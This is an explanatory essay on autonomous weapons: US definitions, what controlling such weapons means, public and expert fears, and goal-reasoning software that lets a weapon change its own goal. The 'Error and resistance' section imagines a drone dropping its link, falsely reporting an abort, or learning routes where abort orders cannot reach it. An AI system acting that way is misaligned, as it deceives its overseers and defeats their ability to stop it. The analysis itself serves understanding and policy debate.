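# Self-directed weapons and the fear of losing control of them

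## What a self-directed weapon is and what it means to control it

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action after a person activates it. Navies and armies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, because people would react too late. Newer ones search a wide area for targets, and engineers are working on software that would plan parts of a mission as well as carry them out. "Losing control" of an autonomous weapon can mean either that it attacks something nobody wanted it to attack or that it keeps operating when somebody tries to stop it.

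A single mission can show how much a commander can leave to a weapon. Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar in a valley. In the simplest case, it knows the radar's coordinates and fires a guided missile at them. The missile corrects its own course for wind and drift, but people decide everything else about the attack. If the crew drove the radar away ten minutes earlier, the missile still flies to those coordinates and hits bare ground.

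A loitering munition is a small drone that carries an explosive charge and circles until its sensors find something that fits a stored description. An air force can use one to attack a radar whose location it doesn't know. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes it as arguably autonomous under the current American definition. The people who launch such a drone choose the kind of target and the area, and the software picks the specific target. If three radars are transmitting in that area, they can't be sure which one the drone will hit.

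A more capable drone also determines how and when to attack. It might wait behind a ridge until the radar starts to transmit, or until other drones arrive so that they can strike together. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate a hunt among several aircraft. The timing of an attack also affects the risk to bystanders, since a bus might be passing the radar at the moment of impact.

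The last thing a commander can hand over is the choice of goal. Some programs can review the goal they are pursuing and replace it with another, which researchers call goal reasoning. If the radar stays silent for an hour, such a program might compute that the mission was meant to blind the air defences, that destroying the generator truck next to the radar would do this equally well, and that the truck is in view. The commander might have wanted exactly that, but the truck might also be supplying power to a field hospital. As far as public accounts show, people have set the goals for the weapons used in combat so far.

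Self-direction is how much of a mission the machine determines for itself, whether that is the target, route, method, timing or goal. A weapon can become more self-directed in one of these without becoming more so in the others. A cruise missile can find its own route around air defences to a building that a person selected weeks earlier, while a radar-hunting drone flies a simple circle and selects its own target.

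### Where the American definition draws the line

Much of the public debate uses terms from the US military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the department's standing policy on these weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The classification therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon that tracks, identifies and ranks targets, times its own shot and homes in at the end is still semi-autonomous under the directive if a person chose the target or a "specific target group". Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

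In the valley example, the drone is semi-autonomous if it is ordered to hit the radar that a reconnaissance aircraft photographed this morning, and autonomous if it is ordered to hit any radar of that model. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated edition of the directive by the man who led the drafting of the 2012 original, calls the wording on target groups the most significant clarification in the 2023 version. Some cases are still hard to classify. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Somebody chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers drones that search the area for individual tanks.

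Whether a weapon counts as self-directed depends on what it is permitted to do as much as on how it is built. Anduril's drones could carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision, so in practice they count as semi-autonomous. An outsider cannot always tell from the hardware whether a weapon is self-directed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as full autonomy, but the manufacturer disputes that.

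The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, points out that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. By this standard, the thirty-year-old Harpy is more autonomous than a modern drone that runs a large neural network but waits for approval. The directive also leaves out mines, cyber tools and anything unarmed, and it does not clearly cover software that plans an operation and proposes targets to a commander. That gap matters for control because such software could shape the goal of an attack without being a weapon. The directive may change soon. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update.

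### Approving, supervising, launching

People can relate to a weapon in action in three ways, usually described as being in, on or out of "the loop".

A person in the loop approves each attack. The drone over the valley finds a transmitter, sends a picture and waits for approval. A person on the loop supervises the drone, which reports what it has found and attacks unless the supervisor objects. A person out of the loop launches the drone and has no further part in what it does. Under the American definition, both the supervised drone and the unsupervised one are autonomous weapons, because their software selects the target.

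If an operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a drone that needs approval does not attack, but a drone that is only supervised goes ahead because nobody has objected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if they lost their link, they would not select targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no such sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires a person to choose the targets.

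According to a second paper by the Congressional Research Service (2026), American policy calls for a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy even a weapon that may then operate with nobody watching it. The directive also requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from an operator. Scharre interprets this as a ban on weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

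### Control as prediction, correction and stopping

Writers on AI often warn of a loss of control without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this omission and defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For the people responsible for a weapon, this means being able to predict what it will do in the conditions it is likely to meet, correct it after launch by giving it another target or a tighter limit, and stop it before it does the harm they want to prevent. Loss of control is a state in which they can no longer do these things.

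People can lose one kind of control over a weapon and keep another. The makers of a radar-hunting drone with no radio link can predict its behaviour fairly well: it will attack any transmitter with a certain signal inside a set area until its fuel runs out. Nobody can correct or stop it after launch, so control depends on that prediction, which in turn depends on whether somebody checked the area for civilian transmitters. An officer beside an automatic gun that defends a base against drones can cut its power, but would struggle to predict which of forty incoming objects it will fire at first, and has no time to redirect it. Control can also change during a flight. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew it themselves for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

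The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a switch that works too late does not meet the definition. Scharre notes that the 2012 rules exempted supervised defensive weapons from special approval only where people were present, who could shut them down by hand if necessary. The 2023 rules extend the exemption to weapons at unstaffed sites and on uncrewed vehicles, where the ability to stop an attack depends on the network.

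Chin and colleagues describe control of such an arrangement as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which breaks if any one step fails. A supervisor with a perfect abort button still has no control if the screen shows a radar where there is a school. They add that control always depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. An operator may lose all control of a drone while the commander, who confined it to an empty valley, still has the control that matters.

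In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons drew up a list that covers many of the same points. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the list says states should ensure that people can anticipate a weapon's effects and deactivate it in time, that it operates within a defined perimeter under a responsible chain of command, and that it cannot significantly modify the parameters of its own mission. The list thus covers prediction and stopping, and the perimeter and fixed mission help keep predictions valid, but it is weak on correction. Elliot Winter, the lawyer who wrote the article, objects that it does not settle how far an operator should be able to intervene while the weapon is operating. Proposals in the legal literature range from a power to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control at all times.

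This disagreement is behind the long-running argument among states over "meaningful human control", the standard that people must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every weapon and setting. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also holds that judgment does not require manual control. On that reading, the radar-hunting drone without a link may be acceptable if somebody predicted its behaviour carefully enough. If the standard demands direct control throughout, the drone is unacceptable however carefully it was launched. Winter favours this strict version as the safest. He does not consider that it rules out any weapon that must work under jamming, even though working under jamming is the main military reason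 for building these weapons now.

### Error and resistance

An error here means that the weapon does something nobody wanted. The drone in the valley makes one when it dives at a civilian weather radar because the signal resembles the one in its memory. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this an "unintended engagement", a term that covers force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. The department lists many possible causes of failure, most of them mundane, including human mistakes, coding errors, broken communications, decoys, jamming and unforeseen situations. If the drone's supervisor sends an abort order and it arrives in time, the drone turns away.

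Resistance means that the weapon acts to defeat human attempts to correct it. For instance, a drone that receives an abort order, or computes that one is likely, might drop the link or report that it has aborted while it flies on. Chin and colleagues find this sense of losing control widespread in writing on advanced AI, which describes systems that actively undermine human control. The directive does not list resistance among its causes, but it does require that people be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

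Older military documents use "loss of control" in another sense. The 2012 directive refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy hacks or captures the weapon. A hijacked drone obeys the wrong people, which is a security problem, separate from error and resistance.

To operators on the ground, an error can look like resistance. A drone that flies on after an abort order may have a dead receiver. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the drone would have done the same thing if there had been no chance of anyone correcting it. A drone with a dead receiver would have, so its failure to abort is an error. The drone resisted if the prospect of correction changed its behavior in a way that kept the correction from working.

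A weapon does not need advanced planning software to make an error. A land mine can kill the wrong person, and so can a drone with a few hundred lines of signal-matching code. Chin and colleagues argue similarly that people can lose control through AI systems far below the level of superintelligence, even if no machine gains control. Resisting human control in the full sense takes much more. The software must represent the fact that people can interfere, compare what happens to its goal with and without the interference, and find steps that prevent it. A cruder form of resistance might arise from training alone. If engineers train a drone in simulation and score every aborted mission as a failure, it may learn to favour routes behind hills where abort orders do not arrive, even though nothing in its program reasons about operators. But such a habit would be narrow, and testers who looked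 for it could probably find it.

This is why improvements in the technology affect the two fears differently. Better recognition and planning should make many errors rarer, but full resistance would require that same planning ability.

### What is in use in late 2026

Weapons that select their own targets have reached the battlefield, though their number is unclear. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that they were not yet in widespread development. In February 2025, however, Russia began deploying the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Ukrainian investigators believe that software chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026). A Ukrainian developer has described an earlier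 experiment near Bakhmut in which drones searched and struck on their own (Сизов, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, 2026).

In July 2026, the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and aims a gun at them automatically. The Pentagon is also reorganising around such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes the schedule for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

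## What the public and experts fear

In nearly every country where pollsters have asked, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Opponents give different reasons, and very few of those who explain their answer in their own words mention a machine turning on its makers, the fear best known from films. Many opponents also shift their views when they learn how accurate the weapon is or hear that a rival already has one.

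### Six fears, and which of them concern control

People may object to the radar-hunting drone over the valley for any of six reasons. It may malfunction and dive at a weather radar. It and the enemy's weapons may react to each other faster than commanders can follow, escalating a skirmish into a war that neither side chose. Its owner may misuse it, for instance to hunt political opponents. It may rebel, meaning that it works against attempts to stop it. After a wrongful strike, it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable. And some people consider it an offence to human dignity for a machine with no notion of death to choose who dies, even if it never picks the wrong target.

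Malfunction, escalation and rebellion are fears about control, and only rebellion involves a weapon that resists its operators. A dictator who misuses a drone may have excellent control over it. The dignity objection would apply equally to a drone that its commander could predict and stop at any moment. The concern about accountability is partly about control, because one reason nobody may be to blame is that nobody could foresee or prevent what the weapon did.

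### What the polls found

The largest series of polls comes from the market-research company Ipsos, which worked for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of ...* (2019) reports an online survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, and then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Across the 26 countries, 61% were against, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Opposition ranged from 78% in Turkey to 37% in India, where half the respondents were in favour, and was 52% in the United States. Overall opposition had been 56% in January 2017.

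Ipsos put the same question to 20,505 adults in 28 countries two years later. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that opposition was again 61%, and that India was again the only country with more supporters than opponents. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) notes that three in four people with a firm opinion were opposed. Its earlier *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that almost three in four respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty ban.

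The sponsor had an interest in the outcome, but the question's wording is fairly neutral. The main limitation is that the question gives people no reason to want such a weapon and no information about how often it makes mistakes, so their answers are first reactions. The online samples in India, China, Brazil and several other countries were also richer, more urban or better educated than the general population.

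Most Americans support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, even after hearing both sides. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents and shows them the best arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. In its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% of 1,202 adults favoured an international treaty to ban the development of these weapons, down from 81% in 2024. Opposition was weaker when Gallup asked whether the United States should develop "AI-enabled autonomous weapons", without mentioning a treaty. According to Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48% were against and 39% in favour. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds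 them* (2025).

Pollsters ran several surveys in early 2026, while the AI company Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, questioned 1,976 adults on February 25. Of these, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, including 81% of both Republicans and Democrats. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research but not deploy them.

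The same pollster questioned 2,200 adults in early March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows how much wording matters, even within one questionnaire. Requiring a human operator to approve lethal force was supported by 72% and opposed by 13%. Asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide alone to take a life, 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. Some people may want human approval as a general rule, with exceptions. Others may have been confused by the second item, a yes-or-no question with "agree" and "disagree" as its answers.

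Opinion on the dispute followed party lines much more closely. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The question was about who may set limits on a technology, so the results are weak evidence of how much people fear the weapons.

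Later in March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 51% of Americans opposed and 36% supported the military's use of AI to select targets, which could include systems that leave the final decision to a person. Opposition was highest among young adults, at 69% of those born from 1997 to 2008. In Ipsos's 2020–21 round, by contrast, opposition across all countries rose with age, from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those over 50. The two polls differ in country, year and question, but young people do not seem to hold a settled view.

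The most detailed recent comparison suggests a different reading of the 61%. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate") (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Most of these publics were therefore lukewarm about autonomous killing and did not reject it outright, at least for a system described as defensive.

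### The reasons people give

In the 2018 Ipsos poll, opponents could choose several reasons from a list. Of these opponents, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable, 45% expected technical failures and 21% thought the weapons would be illegal. The figures were almost the same two years later. Loss of control was not on the list, so an opponent who feared a weapon that ignores its operators could only choose technical failure, the closest option, or "something else", which 9% chose.

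Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had avoided this problem in a 2013 survey by letting people write their own reasons. She describes the results in an article for Good Authority, a political-science site. A majority of the 1,000 Americans she surveyed opposed autonomous weapons. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Some worried that the weapons might malfunction, that terrorists might hack them or that a future tyrant might use them against Americans. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wrote about saving the lives of American troops.

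When the Program for Public Consultation presented arguments for banning self-directed weapons, 74% to 81% of respondents found each one convincing, including the argument that the risk of such weapons "getting out of control is too high". But 60% to 64% also found each argument against a ban convincing, so agreeing with any one argument is weak evidence of what drives a person's view. Morning Consult's February poll has a similar weakness. It found 54% "very concerned" about AI errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene, which is close to loss of control in the sense of failing to stop an error. But all six worries on its list, including online tracking and misinformation, scored between 53% and 56%, so respondents seem to have expressed a general unease about AI more than a ranking of dangers.

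Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether AI might make people lose control over their lives or threaten humanity's existence. With their other views held constant, people who rated these risks higher were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the fully autonomous system. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people who see AI as powerful and dangerous may not want their own army to go without it. Some respondents may also give high scores to most statements, which would produce the same pattern. Opposition to the autonomous system was associated with the moral conviction that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, but this conviction had much less influence than people's view of AI's benefits.

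By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from its second AI poll of that year. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist who worked on the poll, noted that Americans were much more worried about people who use AI to harm others.

### How far opinion moves

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania reported one of the first experiments on how context changes opinion of autonomous weapons. Among Americans given no context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% favoured them. Support was higher in groups that first read that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives. Horowitz later said in a lecture, according to The Colgate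 Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral qualms vanished once they heard that America's adversaries were already developing the technology. Gallup found a milder effect in 2025. Support for American development rose from 39% to 53% when respondents imagined that other countries had built the weapons first, but 32% remained opposed.

The experiment led to a public exchange about what such results mean for law. Campaigners for a ban often cite the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty gives an answer. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate it. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that he had offered people only reasons to like the weapons. She wrote that Horowitz would have been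 the first to complain if she had asked people to imagine weapons that went haywire or turned on their masters. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had started from her finding that people opposed the weapons and wanted to see whether good news about them could shift that opposition. He expected bad news to increase it. Neither had tested how a story about lost control would affect people's views.

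In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, concern about accuracy mattered more than any other fear. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story in which a commander must choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a strike on a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. Among those who read nothing about accuracy, 7% preferred the autonomous drone. If the story said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled. If it gave the remote-controlled drone a modestly higher risk of this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, so that roughly six in ten people preferred the autonomous drone. Giving the autonomous drone a much larger advantage did not raise the odds significantly further. A sizeable minority therefore still wanted a human pilot, even when that meant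 more risk to civilians.

The same team told some respondents that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This had no measurable effect, although 57% of a separate sample thought legal blame would be harder to assign for an autonomous drone. People who cared more about dignity chose the autonomous drone less often, but many set this concern aside when it was even slightly more accurate. Another 300 Americans, who received no risk figures, guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and a remote-controlled one about 37%. Part of the initial dislike thus rests on a belief about error rates, and better weapons could change that belief. But people who guessed the risks were equal also tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone.

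*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These results are hard to reconcile with the two-thirds of opponents who told Ipsos that machines should not be allowed to kill. One explanation is that people oppose these weapons for different reasons. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, used two large American election surveys to sort people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. Moral conviction was common, but some of the opposition depended on results, above all on whether civilians would be safe. The setting also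 matters, because Ipsos asked about a type of weapon in the abstract, whereas the Nigerian story offered two ways to carry out a strike that would happen anyway. Someone who thinks it wrong for machines to kill may also think it wrong to choose the drone that kills more civilians.

The public's initial opposition to these weapons has thus been stable for more than a decade and across very different countries. But it is a poor guide to what people would accept in a war, after their government had told them the weapon was precise and the enemy had it too.

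### What experts have warned about

The best-known expert warning is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published in July 2015. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It mainly argued that an arms race would make the weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and that terrorists, warlords and dictators would get them. It did not predict that the weapons would resist their operators.

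*Slaughterbots*, a short film that the institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2017, dramatises the same fear. Swarms of palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill politicians and students with small explosive charges. The drones work exactly as designed, and the horror is that nobody knows who sent them. Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, considered the scenario far-fetched because armies would develop defences and governments would keep such swarms away from terrorists. Russell and several colleagues replied that he was too confident about both.

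Surveys of specialists are fewer and older than polls of the public. In 2007 Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin surveyed robotics researchers, soldiers, policymakers and members of the public for the US Army. The less control a person had over a weapon, the less acceptable respondents found it. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Baobao Zhang, found overwhelming opposition to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposition to work on military logistics. Soldiers do not seem to be more accepting of autonomous weapons than civilians are. In Carpenter's 2013 poll, 73% of active-duty personnel disapproved, though a sample of 1,000 adults can have included only a few.

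Strategy specialists more often raise escalation, which hardly features in public polls. They argue, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka summarise it, that weapons which decide at machine speed leave commanders less control over events, making accidents and unintended clashes more likely. These specialists write less about weapons rebelling than the press does. The most famous press example is a 2023 story about a "rogue drone" in a US Air Force simulation that never took place.

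The warnings of 2026 are mostly about whether a person takes part in the decision to kill at all. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments at the UN talks in Geneva to oppose the Pentagon's course. Camosy's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), published in a conservative American magazine, argued that putting human lives at the mercy of robots goes against the principles of our civilisation, an objection that more reliable software would not meet.

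### The case that machines could behave better

Arkin, who taught at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that robots should be compared with real soldiers, not ideal ones. Soldiers are afraid, exhausted and sometimes vengeful, and he points to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target. It can combine data from more sensors than a person can and process it faster, and it feels no anger when a comrade dies. Arkin proposed separate software, an "ethical governor", that would block any shot that breaks the laws of war. He also suggested that robots could record and report violations by the soldiers around them. He does not say that existing machines meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium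 until they do.

The usual reply is that the hardest part of following the law is identifying lawful targets. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that no technology yet distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgement does, and that fighters often deliberately hide among civilians. A governor that blocks attacks on civilians cannot protect a farmer whom the sensors have labelled a gunman. Software can also repeat a mistake for a long time because it lacks the awareness of its surroundings that would alert a person to the error. Arkin can answer that this is an engineering problem that may be solved. If it is, the experiments on accuracy suggest that many people would come to agree with him.

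A second reply does not depend on technical progress. A soldier can decide not to shoot a lawful target, and critics think victims lose something important when nobody on the other side can show mercy. Defenders of Arkin's position doubt that it matters much to the dead who or what killed them, and point out that soldiers often fail to show mercy too. So far the public has not taken up Arkin's argument unprompted. Carpenter found almost nobody who supported autonomous weapons because they might commit fewer war crimes. But when the Program for Public Consultation told people that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties, a majority found the argument convincing.

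### Films and ordinary accidents

Some experts argue that stories about rogue machines do harm because they draw attention away from mundane failures. Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that the stories we tell about AI influence how we decide such systems should operate, so stories about killer robots are a dangerous guide. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Scharre as being "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate. He wonders whether people would fear these weapons if the films didn't exist. On this view, the accidents that deserve attention are more like those of the Patriot air-defence system, which has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

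Kevin Young and Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether films explain the opposition to autonomous weapons, and they summarise the results for Good Authority. They asked half the respondents which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked for their view of autonomous weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. The researchers also compared the phrase "killer robots" with more neutral wording. Neither the order nor the phrase made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first, but the effect was limited to the keenest fans, who may differ from other people in many ways besides the films they watch.

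This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the opposition by saying "killer robots". It is weaker evidence about the films' influence, since almost every American grew up with them and a few survey questions can hardly add to that exposure. It also does not address Finn's main worry, which is about decisions. An official who imagines a rebellious machine may insist on an off switch and pay less attention to whether the operator has enough time and information to use it.

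## How a weapon can choose and change its own goals

A weapon can change its own goal only if its software contains a procedure for replacing one goal with another. The best-documented such procedures come from the US Naval Research Laboratory, which has worked on goal reasoning since about 2010. Its researchers have tested them on a small underwater vehicle and in simulated air battles.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey by the researcher who led much of the work, gives two conditions that make the method useful. The operator must be out of reach for at least part of the mission, because otherwise they could send new orders. Designers must also be unable to list in advance which goal suits every situation, since with such a list the program could just look up the answer. Underwater vehicles often meet both conditions because they can be out of contact for weeks, among fishing nets,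 mines, currents and other vessels that nobody can fully predict.

### The goal-driven autonomy cycle

The laboratory's simplest method is goal-driven autonomy. In 2010, *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* described ARTUE, an early program that used this method. An ordinary planning program takes a goal, a starting state and a model of what each action does, and produces a list of actions. A goal-driven program also lists what the sensors should register after each action, and the rest of its cycle depends on these expectations.

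Suppose the drone over the valley runs such a program and has orders to destroy the radar. The program plans for the drone to fly to the valley, circle, detect the radar's signal and dive. It predicts that the drone will detect a signal within ten minutes of arriving.

1. **Detecting a discrepancy.** Ten minutes pass in silence. The program compares this with its expectation and registers a mismatch.
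2. **Explaining it.** The program searches for events that would account for the silence. The crew may have switched the radar off or driven it away, or the drone's receiver may have failed. Suppose it settles on the first explanation.
3. **Forming a new goal.** A rule says that if a radar is switched off and another part of the air defences is in view, the program should propose attacking that part. The cameras show a generator truck, so the program proposes destroying the truck.
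4. **Ranking the goals.** The program now holds two goals, each with a priority, and selects the higher one.
5. **Replanning.** If the truck ranks higher, the planner produces a new plan for attacking it, with new expectations, and the cycle starts again.

The model fixes the order of these steps but not how a program carries them out, and some versions are elaborate. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. The robot interprets overheard phrases such as "Enemy sniper", infers the soldiers' goals from their actions, and selects a goal that fits theirs. If a patrolling squad starts to retreat, the robot can infer a threat that its own sensors have missed and retreat as well.

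### Goal change as a function

Michael Cox, whose formal model Aha presents, writes the whole process as a single function:

β(s, g) → g′

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *g* is the current goal, β (beta) is the procedure that selects goals, and *g′* ("g prime") is the goal it selects. In the valley, *s* is "radar silent for ten minutes, truck in view", *g* is "radar destroyed" and *g′* is "truck destroyed". Usually *g′* is the same as *g*, because nothing has happened that requires a change. A weapon with a fixed goal is the special case in which β always returns *g*.

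Aha adds in a note that *s* is really a belief about the state, so if the sensors are wrong, β works from a false belief. The formula also has no term for the commander. Unless the program receives a new order, the commander's wishes affect the result only as far as someone has built them into the starting goal or the rules inside β.

Cox also breaks goal change into smaller operations, written δ (delta), each of which takes one goal and returns another. An operation might delete a goal, replace it with a subgoal or leave it alone. After *n* operations the result is

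δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g)) …) = g′

Several reasonable operations can add up to an unreasonable change in the goal. "Destroy the radar" might become "disable the radar", then "cut the radar's power" and finally "destroy the generator". Each step follows from the one before, but the commander who gave the first order might have forbidden the last. The formula doesn't compare the final goal with the original one, so engineers would have to add that check.

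### The underwater trials

Aha's group installed a goal-driven program on an Iver2, a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle less than 15 centimetres in diameter. The vehicle's task, taken from mine clearance, was to reach a starting point, survey an area in parallel lanes and return to where it was launched. The return mattered because the Navy had lost four underwater vehicles, worth a million dollars in total, during a 2010 exercise and found them only after an intense search.

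During the survey, the researchers simulated an uncrewed surface vessel crossing the area. In some runs the vessel produced only engine noise. The program registered the unexpected noise as a discrepancy and inferred that a vessel was nearby, but no rule called for a new goal, so the survey continued. In other runs the vessel also sent out sonar pings, which the researchers had defined as a sign that it was hunting the vehicle. The program then formed the goal of retreating to a safe point and ranked it above the survey. The vehicle circled there until the pinging stopped, then went back and finished the survey.

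The program responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials, in which the researchers varied the vessel's route and whether it was hostile. It also responded correctly in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, half of them with a hostile vessel. The bay trials used a real vehicle, but the intruder and its sonar were simulated, and the sea was calm. The program also already contained a rule giving the right response to a ping. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who published the trials in full, call the work "preliminary" and the scenario "notional". The trials are good evidence that the cycle can run on a small vehicle's single-core processor, but they are too few and too simple to show much about its reliability in a contested sea.

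### The Tactical Battle Manager

In 2017 the laboratory presented the Tactical Battle Manager, a program much closer to a weapon. It has flown only in simulators, where it controls an uncrewed fighter as wingman to a human pilot. The battles take place beyond visual range, with aircraft firing missiles at targets up to about 50 kilometres away.

The program's designers defined several "desires", such as keeping the aircraft safe, keeping a teammate safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. For each desire, a function converts sensor data into a score between 0 and 1. A goal, g = ⟨pref₁, …, prefₘ⟩, is a list of preferred scores, one for each of the *m* desires. To pursue a goal, the program takes tactics from a library written by air-combat experts, fills in details such as headings and targets, and runs each version through a fast simulation. It then selects the plan whose predicted scores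 are closest to the preferred ones.

In an invented example, a wingman has three desires: its own safety, the pilot's safety and aggression. An escort goal might be ⟨0.9, 0.9, 0.2⟩. The simulation predicts that staying close to the pilot would score ⟨0.8, 0.9, 0.3⟩ and that attacking the nearest enemy would score ⟨0.4, 0.7, 0.9⟩. The differences from the goal add up to 0.2 for staying and 1.4 for attacking, so the wingman stays. If the goal changes to ⟨0.5, 0.6, 0.9⟩ while the plans and predictions stay the same, the totals become 1.2 for staying and 0.2 for attacking, so the wingman leaves to attack.

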